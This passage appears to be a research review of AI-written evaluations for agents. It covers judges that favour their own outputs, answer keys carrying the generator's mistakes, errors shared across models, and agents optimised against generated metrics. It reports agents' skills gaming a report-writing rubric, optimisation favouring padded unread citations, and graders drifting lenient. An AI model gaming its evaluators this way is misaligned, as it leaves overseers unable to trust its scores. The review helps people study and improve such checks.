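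Reversing the direction of translation gave clearer evidence that language skill matters. When the models wrote in English and translated into Bemba or Aymara, the bias stayed between -0.15 and 0.15. The three models' English texts were also about equally varied.

### Filtering for variety

If repetitive texts cause the bias, removing them should reduce it. From each model's 200 texts, Xu and colleagues selected the 50 least similar to the model's other texts, the 50 most similar, and 50 at random. The table shows the average self-bias for Bemba and Aymara.

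| Who scored | Texts | Gemini | GPT | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent metric | Least varied | −0.240 | −0.296 | −0.205 |
| Independent metric | Random | −0.207 | −0.240 | −0.053 |
| Independent metric | Most varied | −0.170 | −0.195 | 0.045 |
| The model itself | Least varied | −0.400 | −0.280 | −0.685 |
| The model itself | Random | −0.342 | −0.256 | −0.616 |
| The model itself | Most varied | −0.250 | −0.265 | −0.600 |

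With an independent metric, the most varied texts produced significantly less bias than the least varied ones for all three models. When the models did their own scoring, the difference was significant only for Gemini and Claude.

The random texts are a fairer baseline, because few developers would choose the least varied ones. Against that baseline, filtering barely changed the results for GPT and Claude when they scored their own tests. It also requires generating four times as many texts as the test needs. Filtering is worth trying when the judge is independent, but it does little to reduce a judge's bias towards its own work.

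### Chat prompts and weaker models

Xu and colleagues repeated the experiment with open-ended chat prompts. In Bemba, the self-bias was −0.385 for Gemini, −0.218 for GPT and −0.180 for Claude. Their statement that the bias was close to zero in English and Korean is true only of Gemini and Claude. GPT's bias was about −0.21 in both languages, almost the same as in Bemba, so testing in English does not always avoid self-bias.

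The method worked much better when strong models tested weaker ones. Gemini, GPT and Claude each used their Bemba benchmarks to rank three open models, and all put Gemma 3 27B first, Mistral Large second and Qwen3-32B third. The average ranks were also similar, except that GPT placed Qwen somewhat lower than the others. Gemini showed no sign of favouring Gemma, although Google makes both.

Xu and colleagues conclude that a frontier model can reliably test open models when the gap in quality is large. This is reasonable, although the three benchmarks could agree because they share an error. Their conclusion would help a team that uses a frontier model to choose between small models for its hotel agent, but not a team choosing between frontier models.

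### Wrong answer keys

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SILENCER*, measured self-bias against human-made tests instead of other models' rankings. They divide a model's accuracy by the average accuracy of a group of reference models, which adjusts for how hard each test is. Self-bias is this relative accuracy on the model's own test minus its relative accuracy on the human-made one:

$$B(M) = \frac{a_{\text{own}}(M)}{\bar a_{\text{own}}} - \frac{a_{\text{human}}(M)}{\bar a_{\text{human}}}$$

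Here $a$ is the model's accuracy and $\bar a$ is the reference models' average. Suppose a model scores 80% on its own test, where the average is 64%, and 69% on a human-made test, where the average is 60%. Its self-bias is 1.25 − 1.15 = 0.10. A positive value means the model's own test favours it.

Seven models wrote multiple-choice tests, and their average self-bias was 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding. A human-made test is a more reliable standard than other models' judgements, but it can leak into training data. Yuan and colleagues found signs of leakage for two models in mathematics and four in language understanding. Leakage raises a model's score on the human-made test, so the measurement understates its self-bias.

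To find the sources of the bias, they changed one part of the test at a time.

| Possible source | How they isolated it | Bias in mathematics | Bias in language understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers in the key | The model wrote the answer key for human-written questions | 0.092 | 0.055 |
| Choice of subject matter | OpenAI's o3-mini reworded and answered the model's questions | 0.025 | 0.008 |
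| Style | The model reworded human-written questions | 0.021 | 0.006 |

The three figures add up to more than the total bias, so the sources must overlap. Wrong answers in the key were by far the largest source. When a model takes the test, it tends to repeat the mistakes it made when writing the key, and those mistakes are scored as correct. If a generator misreads the hotel's cancellation policy, an agent built on the same model may misread it the same way and pass.

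Yuan and colleagues also prove that, on average, models score at least as well with their own answer keys as with keys from models chosen at random from the group:

$$E_{\text{own}} - E_{\text{random}} = \frac{1}{2T^2}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\sum_{j=1}^{T}\sum_{y}\left(p_i(y) - p_j(y)\right)^2 \ge 0$$

Here $T$ is the number of models, and $p_i(y)$ is the probability that model $i$ gives answer $y$. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and one model chooses the first 80% of the time and another chooses it 30% of the time. The models score 63% on average when each is graded with its own answer key, and 50.5% when the key is picked at random from the two. The formula doesn't include the true answer, so models can gain this advantage without being right more often.

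The translation experiment had no answer key, so the judge alone determined which translations counted as good. In both studies, much of the bias came from whatever set the standard for a right answer. So for a hotel agent, having a person confirm the expected database state would probably reduce self-bias more than having another model reword the requests.

### Combining several generators

Silencer, the system that Yuan and colleagues built to reduce this bias, uses several generators and has four remedies:

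1. The generators share their lists of topics and question types, and each builds its questions from the combined list.
2. A randomly chosen generator rewords each question.
3. Every generator answers every question. The model that wrote the question reads all the answers and their reasoning, then revises its key.
4. The system combines the tests into one, giving more weight to tests whose scores agree with those of the combined test. It recalculates the weights until they stop changing.

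The table shows the results of each step in mathematics. The correlation is between models' scores on the generated test and their scores on the human-made one.

| Version | Self-bias | Correlation with the human-made test |
|---|---|---|
| One generator | 0.121 | 0.786 |
| With the first three remedies | 0.100 | 0.837 |
| Tests then combined with equal weights | 0.022 | 0.922 |
| Tests combined with adjusted weights | 0.014 | 0.939 |

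Across three subjects and two methods of writing questions, Silencer reduced average self-bias from 0.113 to 0.009 and raised average correlation from 0.655 to 0.833. It used about 30% more tokens.

Most of the improvement in mathematics came from simply combining the tests. Part of this is dilution, since with seven equally weighted generators, each model writes only one question in seven. The higher correlation suggests that the combined test is more accurate as well as fairer.

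With three generators, adjusting the weights barely reduced self-bias, from 0.031 with equal weights to 0.030. The adjustment also gives more weight to generators that agree with the others, so if most of them share a mistake, a generator that avoids it may lose weight.

### Judges with explicit rubrics

In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) tested whether a clear rubric stops a judge from favouring its own work, using 12 models as both writers and judges. Two of their three benchmarks have criteria that a program can check. IFEval contains instructions such as "no commas", and LiveCodeBench contains tests that code either passes or fails. The third, HealthBench, uses rubrics written by physicians.

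They looked only at criteria that an output had failed and counted how often the judge wrongly marked them as met. They then compared the judge's error rate on its own outputs with its rate on those of unrelated models:

$$\text{self-preference ratio} = \frac{\text{false-pass rate on the judge's own outputs}}{\text{average false-pass rate on unrelated models' outputs}}$$

A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. The table shows six of the 12 judges.

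| Judge | IFEval | LiveCodeBench | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.47 | 20.15 | 1.54 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 1.30 | 5.97 | 1.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 | 1.78 | 0.93 |
| Qwen3 235B | 1.30 | 0.83 | 1.12 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.08 | 1.03 | 1.10 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.12 | 1.34 | 0.71 |

GPT-5's ratio of 20 is large, but it may be based on few errors, because GPT-5 was the most accurate judge on LiveCodeBench, with 97% of its verdicts correct. Its own failures could also be harder to spot than those of weaker models. To check this, Pombal and colleagues grouped programs by how difficult they were to judge. In the three hardest of the four groups, GPT-5's ratio was still between 7 and 15.

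HealthBench has no program to supply the right verdicts, so a majority vote of five judges was used instead. After an adjustment for GPT-5's general leniency, it still gave itself almost 5 extra points out of 100. The two Llama models scored their own outputs more harshly than those of other models. Self-preference was stronger for criteria that deduct points for bad behaviour and weaker for criteria about following instructions. A rubric for the hotel agent might therefore do better to award points for getting consent than to deduct them for charging without it.

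A majority vote of five judges from different families reduced the ratio for GPT-5's code from 20.15 to 4.18, but made no significant difference on IFEval. Giving GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 more time to reason didn't reduce their self-preference.

### Self-preference or plain confusion?

A judge may prefer its own output because that output is better, not because the judge is biased. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) found that stronger models favour their own answers more, but that much of this preference is for answers that are in fact better. Judges still favour their own worse answers, mainly on tasks they do badly.

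Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, argue that even much of the harmful kind is plain confusion. A judge that couldn't solve a problem may also be unable to tell a right answer from a wrong one, whoever wrote them. They therefore replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question:

$$\Delta = P(\text{judge picks its own wrong answer}) - P(\text{judge picks another model's wrong answer})$$

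On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, Llama 3.3 70B favoured its own wrong answers with an average probability of 65.4%. For other models' wrong answers, the probability was about 42%, so only about 23 percentage points can be self-preference. On mathematics problems, there was no difference between the two. Across all the repeated experiments, only 10.4% of the self-preference measured by earlier methods remained.

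This is strong evidence that earlier studies overstated self-preference. But most of the models were old, and the judges chose between two answers instead of applying a rubric. Pombal and colleagues ran a similar check on HealthBench, using only criteria that GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had both failed. GPT-5 was still 1.46 times as likely to pass its own response. Self-preference is probably much smaller than the early figures suggested, but some judges do show it.

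An official answer in the rubric may leave a model little room to favour its own family. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (Lin, 2026), GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 answered 24 exam questions and graded their own and each other's answers. GPT-5.6 Sol had extracted the rubrics from official exam papers, and most included the official answer. Neither model favoured its own family, and the differences were about one hundredth of full marks. With only one model per family and so few questions, the study can't rule out this bias.

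Lin also removed parts of the rubrics for 12 questions. Without the detailed criteria, the judges agreed about as well as before. When the official answer was removed too, agreement fell from 0.888 to 0.628, on a scale where 1 means the judges are interchangeable. Most generated evaluations have no official answer, so the generator's own answer has to take its place.

### Judges of agents

There is little evidence about agents, and it is mixed. *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026) tested agents that handle customer complaints, using four models as judges. Each judge gave its largest advantage to agents built on its own model family. The effect was strongest for Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3-32B, and much smaller for GPT-5. However, GPT-5 had the strongest self-preference in the study by Pombal and colleagues, so a judge that is nearly neutral on one task may not be on another.

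*Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) scored three agents that search the literature and write reports, using expert-written rubrics. As judges, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both ranked Google's Gemini agent first and OpenAI's second. Google's lead was 0.039 with the Gemini judge and 0.072 with the Claude judge, so the Gemini judge showed no sign of favouring its own family over the runner-up.

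*LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) suggests evaluating with a model family that isn't used in any of the systems being tested. It warns that some bias may remain because different families train on much of the same data. Keeping them separate is easy for a hotel agent built on a single model, but harder when the developer wants to compare agents built on GPT, Claude and Gemini, because the strongest judges come from the same three families. The developer can then have a program check the reservation, use a judge from each family for the rest of the agent's work, and see whether each judge ranks its own family's agent higher than the other two judges do.

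## What is lost when the evaluator and the agent share a stack?

An evaluator that shares a stack with the agent can miss mistakes it would have made itself. This is different from self-bias. An evaluator that favours no model may still pass a bad run because it shares the agent's wrong standard for a good run.

Suppose the hotel agent's instructions say only "Confirm every booking with the traveller" and don't specify that the traveller has to agree before the charge. The agent takes this to mean sending a confirmation, so it charges the card and then writes "Your booking is confirmed". The generator runs on the same model, interprets the instruction the same way, and writes the criterion "The agent sent a confirmation with the hotel, dates and price". A judge that applies this criterion correctly then passes every run in which the agent charged the card without consent.

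### How much a shared blind spot costs

Suppose the agent fails 20% of its tasks, and an independent evaluator misses one failure in ten. Then the evaluator wrongly passes 2% of all tasks. If it never marks a successful run as a failure, it reports a pass rate of 82% instead of the true 80%.

Now suppose that half of the failures come from the misreading of "confirm", and that the evaluator shares this misreading and misses all of these failures, which make up 10% of all tasks. The evaluator also misses a tenth of the other failures, which adds 1%. In total, 11% of tasks pass wrongly and the measured pass rate is 91%.

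Adding a second evaluator and requiring both to pass a task hardly helps if the second comes from the same stack. It catches most of the 1% but none of the 10%, so 10.1% of tasks still pass wrongly. In general, with $k$ evaluators, the share of tasks that pass wrongly is

$$W_k = f\left(s + (1-s)\,m^k\right)$$

where $f$ is the agent's failure rate, $s$ is the share of failures that come from the common misreading, and $m$ is each evaluator's miss rate on the rest. However many evaluators the developer adds, $W_k$ never falls below $fs$, which is 10% here. The two evaluators would also agree on 98.2% of tasks, so a developer who checks only their agreement would find it reassuring.

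*The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) makes the same argument about code review. It describes a coding model and a reviewing model from one family as "two samples from the same prior" and recommends giving the reviewer an external specification to check against. That helps if the specification is clear and correct, but the two models also share the specification.

### What can be shared

| Shared component | Fault it lets through in the hotel example | Would another vendor's judge catch it? |
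|---|---|---|
| Base model or family | Agent and generator both read "confirm" as sending a confirmation after the charge | Perhaps, if it reads the word differently |
| Written specification | The instructions give an outdated cancellation deadline, so the agent quotes it and the rubric requires it | No, because it reads the same instructions |
| Framework and trace format | The log keeps messages and tool calls in separate lists without times, so it doesn't show whether consent came first | No, because the evidence is missing |
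| Training data | Agent and judge both learned from old web pages that the city has no tourist tax, so neither notices that the total is too low | Only if it learned from other sources |
| Machines that run the scoring | Agent and scoring program both read a stale copy of the reservations table, in which a failed booking still appears | No, because it gets the same wrong data |

Many experiments, including the all-Claude one on EvalAgent, can't separate these causes. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) acknowledges a similar limit. Its agents and judges all came from one model family, so it can't show which faults are common to model judges in general and which are specific to that family.

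### Code and tests from one model

Programming offers the most direct evidence, because a reference program supplies the right answer. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, had five models write programs and kept faulty ones that failed no more than half of the reference tests. They then had the models write tests both in a conversation that already contained the request for code and the faulty program, and in a new one containing only the task description.

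Tests written after the faulty code detected about 14% of the faults, while those written from the description alone detected 25%. Neither the number of tests nor the amount of code they covered explained the difference. Tests written from the description detected the faulty behaviour more often, even though in many cases they reached it less often. This suggests that many of the other tests triggered the fault but recorded the wrong output as the expected one. Asking the model to reason step by step or to check its tests did not remove the disadvantage.

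The experiment measures what is lost when the evaluator and the agent share a conversation, but not everything that is lost when they share a model. Even in the fresh conversation, the same model may have misread the task in the same way, which could be one reason it missed 75% of the faults. Another is that Konstantinou and colleagues deliberately chose faults that were hard to find.

*Who Verifies the Builder?* (Sion and April, 2026) found a similar benefit from a fresh conversation, but for a different reason. Claude Sonnet 5.5 built three small services from written specifications and wrote its own tests, which were then checked against 46 planted faults.

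| Who wrote the tests | Faults detected |
|---|---|
| The builder | 85.1% |
| The same model in a fresh conversation, from the specification alone | 90.6% |
| The same model in a fresh conversation, from the specification and then the code | 95.4% |
| GPT-5.5 in a fresh conversation, from the specification and then the code | 85.1% |

The builder's programs were correct in all 15 runs, so there was no shared misreading to find, but its tests had gaps. One specification required the service to recognise a repeated payment request even if the user had logged in again. The builder implemented this correctly but never tested it, so its tests missed a planted fault that broke this behaviour. Part of the fresh verifier's advantage may come from extra work, since it also received altered programs that its first tests had failed to catch.

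The specifications in this study were unusually precise, but agents' instructions are often less so. Sion and April deliberately left a few points open, such as whether an empty payment identifier is valid. When the same model read the specification before the code, it flagged that ambiguity in all five runs, while the builder never did. If a generator flags an ambiguous word in an agent's instructions, such as "confirm", the developer can define it before anyone writes a rubric.

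### Separate authors can make the same mistake

Programmers' mistakes can coincide even when they share only the task. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested a method for building safe software in which several teams each write a program for the same task and a vote among the programs decides the output. The method works best if the programs fail independently.

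Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from one specification for a simplified anti-missile system, which decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. They were told not to discuss the work with one another. Each program had to pass 200 tests before it entered the experiment, and then ran on a million random inputs. Of the 27 programs, 23 gave the right result on more than 99.9% of the inputs.

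Two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. Given their individual failure rates, we would expect this on only about 126 inputs if the programs had failed independently. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

About half of the faults involved two or more programs. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives the wrong answer in borderline cases because of rounding. More than one programmer forgot that three points can lie on a straight line in two ways, depending on which point is in the middle. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone. They did not blame the specification, which earlier use had helped to correct.

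The result comes from one small problem and mostly inexperienced programmers, and supporters of the voting method disputed it. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused these critics of misrepresenting the experiment. They had concluded only that calculations that assume independence can overstate the method's reliability, not that the method never works.

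Programs written by language models show the same pattern. For one problem in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), 254 solutions were too slow on large inputs, and four models wrote 209 of them. The strongest models avoided this fault. Programs that seemed to fail in different ways often had the same underlying mistake.

### Do different models make different mistakes?

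*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer to exam questions that both got wrong. In one set of 71 models, pairs agreed 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. In another set of 349 models, pairs agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more on wrong answers. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. These shared errors may be the most plausible wrong answers, but a judge with no answer key still marks an answer as correct when it would have given the same one. Kim and colleagues found that such judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially related ones, and underrated more accurate models.

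In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), Goel, Strüber and colleagues measured this similarity with a variant of Cohen's κ in which the agreement expected by chance depends on the two models' accuracy. Two independent models that each get 80% of four-option questions right would agree on about 65% of them. If they actually agree on 83%, the score is (0.83 − 0.65)/(1 − 0.65) ≈ 0.51.

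In one study, nine judge models marked answers from 39 models without an answer key. All nine gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, even after controlling for the models' real accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, Qwen2.5-7B was right 41% of the time and Llama-3.1-70B 51%. The judge therefore ranked the two models in the wrong order, although it was not grading its own answers.

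Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models improve. If this continues, replacing both the agent and the judge with newer models could reduce the number of failures but raise the share that the judge can't detect.

### What a panel of vendors adds

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated how much independent information a panel contains. Nine judges from seven model families decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The number of effective votes is

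$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar\phi}$$

where $k$ is the number of judges and $\bar\phi$ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, this comes to 2.18. Even an unlimited number of judges with this correlation would supply only about 2.6 votes.

The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, almost the same as the best single judge at 71.8%. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. Some of these "errors" may be reasonable readings, because the correct answer was defined as the one most of 100 people chose, and those people were divided on many items. But agent evaluations need a second opinion on ambiguous wording such as "confirm".

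Voting among models can even be less accurate than using the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%.

A model from another family can still be useful as a checker. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) compared models checking their own answers, answers from other models in their family and answers from other families. They measured how much more accurate the accepted answers were than all the answers. If a model is right 60% of the time and 75% of the answers the checker accepts are right, the gain is 15 points. Gains were largest when the checker came from another family and smallest when a model checked itself. Better solvers were also more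 likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or their own family.

Shared blind spots are one possible reason. Another is that, as Lu and colleagues point out, newer reasoning models already check their work while solving a problem, which leaves fewer errors for a second check to find.

In the study by Sion and April, switching vendors did not help, since GPT-5.5 found fewer faults than Claude did in a fresh conversation. The study used only one model from each vendor, so the gap could reflect how well each model writes tests. Choosing a judge therefore means weighing independence against competence, and a weak judge from another vendor may be worse than a strong one from the same family.

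*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) shows that independence is not enough if the reviewers can't recognise a mistake. Ten current models reviewed correct and incorrect code written by the same ten models. The four Claude models, two GLM models and Kimi K3 accepted 77% to 95% of the incorrect code, while the three GPT models rejected 41% to 58% of the correct code. On average, the reviewers were right 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

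### When the agent learned from the judge

Two models with different names and makers may still be related through their training data. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, trained copies of a small model on answers written by different large models, then had the large models judge the copies against each other. For each copy, they compared its win rate under its own teacher, $w_{\text{own}}$, with its win rate under the other teacher, $w_{\text{other}}$. The leakage score is the average over both copies of

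$$\frac{w_{\text{own}} - w_{\text{other}}}{w_{\text{own}} + w_{\text{other}}}$$

If each teacher gives its own pupil 62% of the wins and the other teacher gives that pupil 38%, the score is 24%. The table shows the results for Mistral-7B with GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash as the original teachers.

| Judge's relation to the model that wrote the training answers | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
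| The writer had itself learned from the judge | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Different model in the same series | 8.9% |
| Different series from the same company | 2.8% |

This is favouritism rather than a failure to notice a mistake, but it shows a link between the judge and the agent that you couldn't see from a list of model names. Passing the training data through another model barely weakened the favouritism. A developer who trains a small hotel agent on conversations written by GPT shouldn't treat a GPT judge as independent.

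The judges could not reliably recognise answers from their own student models, but a simple text classifier identified the teacher model 82% of the time. In a later test, rewriting the answers to remove their style cut the score for GPT and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%. But the effect was close to zero between GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, and all of these models are now old.

### Faults that no change of model can fix

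*trajectory-judge* shows how much an evaluation depends on what the trace contains. It inserted known faults into correct runs of a simulated support desk, and four kinds of fault left the agent's reply unchanged. A judge that received only the request and the reply could not distinguish runs with these faults from the correct versions, because their requests and replies were identical. It flagged between 34% and 76% of the faulty runs and flagged the correct versions just as often.

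When the same model received every step and had to check each one, it flagged all of these faults and none of the 100 correct runs. A stronger judge from another vendor would have done no better than this model if neither had seen the steps.

A bug in the software that runs the tests can also affect every program at once. Sion and April discovered after their experiment that their software had called every test function without its inputs. As a result, 282 tests failed on every program, including the correct reference. The strictest reading of the results would have blocked a correct program in 14 of 15 runs of the two-step verifier from the builder's own model family. When they ran those tests properly, the number fell to eight.

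They found the defect after the builder rejected complaints about code that was correct. A defect that made every test pass would probably have lasted longer, because an agent has no reason to dispute a good score.

### When a shared blind spot matters less

A developer who only wants to know which of two versions is better can tolerate a bias that affects both equally. The next table continues the earlier example. Its evaluator misses every failure caused by the misreading and a tenth of the other failures.

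| Version of the hotel agent | Failures from misreading "confirm" | Other failures | True pass rate | Measured pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current version | 10% | 10% | 80% | 91% |
| Searches better | 10% | 6% | 84% | 94.6% |
| Asks before charging | 0% | 10% | 90% | 91% |
| Asks before charging, but searches slightly worse | 0% | 12% | 88% | 89.2% |

The evaluator correctly ranks the version with better search above the current one. But it gives no credit for asking first, which is the largest improvement in the table. It also ranks the last version below the current one, although the last version's true pass rate is eight points higher. A comparison is safe only if the change does not affect the shared blind spot, and the developer may not know what that blind spot is.

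A check from outside the stack can catch errors that the agent's own tests miss, but only in the parts of the work it covers. Cuadron and Gupta gave coding agents chains of 20 requests, each of which built on the agent's earlier code. Left alone, the agents usually submitted work once their own tests passed, and they completed 51% of the chains. The researchers then ran hidden tests taken from the original developers' work. After each failure, they told the agent only that verification had failed and gave it one chance to repair the code. Completion rose to 59%. Restarting the agent without this message did not help, so the gain came from the outside verdict rather than the extra attempt.

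For the hotel agent, a person could read one run in which the charge came before the agreement and mark it as a failure. The rubric passes that run, so the two verdicts conflict, which exposes the misreading. A program can then check the order of the agreement and the charge in every trace. But if the generator writes the program from its own reading of "confirm", the program will look for a message after the charge and repeat the mistake every time.

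## What happens when an agent is improved against an evaluation that AI wrote?

Optimising an agent against a generated evaluation can improve the agent, but it also rewards changes that exploit the evaluation's errors. A slightly wrong score can still be useful if it only informs a developer, but the same errors do more harm when the score determines which version of the agent is kept.

In most of the systems in this section, an optimiser, usually another language model, edits the agent's instructions or written skills without changing the weights of the agent's model. The optimiser then runs the new version and uses the results to decide what to keep or change next.

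Suppose a generator writes a metric for an agent that produces research reports. A judge marks each report's accuracy out of 100. The report also earns 5 points for each source it cites, up to 100, and the metric averages the two scores. Among agents that nobody has optimised, the metric might work fairly well, because careful reports tend to cite more sources.

| Version of the agent | Accuracy | Sources cited | Score |
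|---|---|---|---|
| Current version | 70 | 8 | 55 |
| Checks its facts | 80 | 8 | 60 |
| Adds 12 sources it hasn't read | 65 | 20 | 82.5 |

An optimiser that follows this score will choose the least accurate version. Training a model's weights on a flawed grader carries the same risk. The lay summary of *Conversation for Non-verifiable Learning* gives the example of a grader that rates longer answers above better ones, a bias that training then builds into the model.

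Google's *Driving the Agent Quality Flywheel from Your Coding Agent* sensibly recommends that whatever proposes a fix should never grade it. That would not help here, because a separate service applying the same metric would still give the padded report 82.5.

### A metric anchored to ten examples

Many tasks have no trusted metric to optimise against. In *Who Grades the Grader?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to evolve one alongside the agent. Their system, Double Ratchet, has two loops. One writes, revises and retires the agent's skills, as in the same team's earlier system, described in *Ratchet* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026). The other builds the metric that drives the skill loop.

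The metric combines small detectors, each of which looks for one kind of fault. For the hotel agent, one detector could look for a charge before the traveller agreed and another for a price that differs from the database. A developer can inspect these detectors, which is harder with a judge's overall impression. The metric loop tries different combinations under three constraints:

1. The metric should agree with an anchor, a reference set of only ten items.
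2. It should fit the consensus on a larger set of outputs that have no labels.
3. It has to pass an audit against a second anchor that the loop never reads.

A bad metric can match ten items by luck. If each item is either good or bad, a metric that scores at random has a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting all ten right, so a search through 2,000 such metrics would find about two that look perfect. The second anchor can expose them, as long as the search never uses that anchor's results to choose a metric.

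Zhang and colleagues tested the system on short programming problems (MBPP+), database queries for businesses (Spider 2.0-Snow) and report writing. They compared it with the same skill loop driven by the right answers or, where there were none, by the best available rubric:

$$\text{share of gain kept} = \frac{S_{\text{evolved}} - S_{\text{start}}}{S_{\text{trusted}} - S_{\text{start}}}$$

Here $S_{\text{start}}$ is the agent's score on held-out tasks before optimisation, and the other two terms are its scores after optimisation with the evolved metric and with the trusted one. If an agent starts at 60% and reaches 70% with the trusted metric, reaching 68.8% with the evolved metric would keep 88% of the gain.

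Zhang and colleagues report shares of 88% to 110%, which is a strong result for such a small anchor. A share above 100% doesn't mean that the evolved metric is better than the ground truth. In the example, with 100 held-out tasks, one extra success would raise the share by ten percentage points.

When the researchers removed the safeguards that tied the metric to the anchor, the metric collapsed into a vacuous detector, one that can't tell good work from bad. An anchor can prevent this because a detector that never reports a fault gets every faulty item in the anchor wrong. Agreement among detectors is not enough, since detectors that never report a fault agree perfectly. Removing the process for revising and retiring detectors did not cause a collapse.

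The anchor did not prevent every kind of gaming. In report writing, the evolved skills came to exploit the rubric, which was detected only with an independent judge. One detector was enough to repair the metric. A judge that took the task into account then preferred the new reports to the pre-optimisation ones in 77% of the pairs where it chose a winner.

That 77% excludes ties and comes from a model rather than readers. The episode also weakens the report-writing part of the 88% to 110% result, because a rubric that the skills can game is a poor measure of their gain. The episode is better evidence for keeping a judge outside the loop, provided the judge doesn't miss the same problems as the metric.

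### Should the grader change as the agent improves?

A better agent makes subtler mistakes, which an old grader may miss. Cambridge ML Systems Lab's *who evaluates the evaluator* (2026) argues that the evaluation of a self-improving system has to improve automatically along with it. The post explains the method in *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026), which develops agents and evaluators together. The evaluator stays fixed during each stage of the search, but a new one may replace it between stages. Held-out correct answers guide the choice.

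If a system changes both the agent and its grader, and rewards the grader whenever the agent's score goes up, the grader can earn the reward by becoming lenient. *DecoEvo* (2026) therefore never counts the agent's total score in favour of a change to the rubric writer. It also keeps the benchmark's own rubrics out of optimisation. But one model plays every role, so the agent and the rubric writer may still misread a task in the same way.

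*SkillCoach* (2026) restricts how its rubric can be edited. The model that revises the rubric can propose only one small patch at a time, has no access to the validation runs, and may not change the score weights or the external verifier. In the hotel example, such a model could clarify what counts as consent, but it could not lower the weight of the consent criterion even if the agent kept failing it.

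### DUET

*DUET* (Gao, Pal and colleagues, 2026) revises both an agent and its grader. The agent attempts a batch of tasks, and the grader inspects the results with tools, then gives each a score and a written critique. A third model uses these to edit the grader's instructions in odd rounds and the agent's in even ones. It is allowed fewer edits over time. DUET also returns more often to tasks whose scores have recently changed, on the grounds that more can still be learned from them.

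The edits use no reference answers. A separate labelled set is used only to choose which versions to keep and when to stop. Final scores come from held-out tasks and each benchmark's own evaluator.

In the main experiment, Claude Opus 4.8 served as both agent and grader, and both started with almost no instructions. The competing methods, SkillOpt and GEPA, improve the agent against a grader that never changes. The table shows the better of their two results in each case.

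| Benchmark | Starting agent | Best rival, starting grader | Best rival, benchmark's own evaluator | DUET | Grader accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial questions | 92.8 | 94.4 | 95.9 | 96.5 | 67.9 → 75.0 |
| τ²-bench | 80.3 | 84.7 | 83.9 | 89.4 | 88.7 → 89.3 |
| GDPval (professional work in Excel) | 47.6 | 50.7 | 50.7 | 52.2 | 68.4 → 78.5 |
| SpreadsheetBench | 72.6 | 82.8 | 83.4 | 84.7 | 71.9 → 72.8 |

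Grader accuracy is how often the grader and the benchmark's evaluator agreed on which of two outputs was better, with half credit for ties. DUET came first on every benchmark, but some of its leads are small compared with the variation between runs. On τ²-bench, for instance, it beat the best rival that used the starting grader by 4.7 points, while that rival's three runs had a standard deviation of 6.4.

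Gao and colleagues attribute the gain to improving the agent and grader together, but their results suggest that a better grader explains only part of it. On SpreadsheetBench, the agent improved by 12 points while the grader barely changed. On the financial questions, a version of DUET that took tasks in a fixed order ended with a less accurate grader than it started with (62.7%, down from 67.9%), yet its agent reached 95.9.

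DUET also beat both rivals on every benchmark when all three methods used the benchmark's own evaluator and DUET improved only the agent. Much of its advantage may therefore come from how it chooses tasks and edits instructions. A grader's critiques might also help an agent even when the grader's scores are unreliable, because an optimiser can still act on a correctly described fault.

Some of the final scores are more independent than others. τ²-bench and SpreadsheetBench check results against expected outcomes, while the other two rely on model judges. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that they collected no human judgements.

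### Verify by Doing

DUET learns from many tasks, whereas the system in *Verify by Doing* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adapts to one task at a time and then starts afresh. Its evaluator checks what the agent did by opening files, reading spreadsheet cells or querying an application, rather than relying on the agent's account. A third component, the editor, uses these findings to change the agent's procedures, the evaluator's procedures or both.

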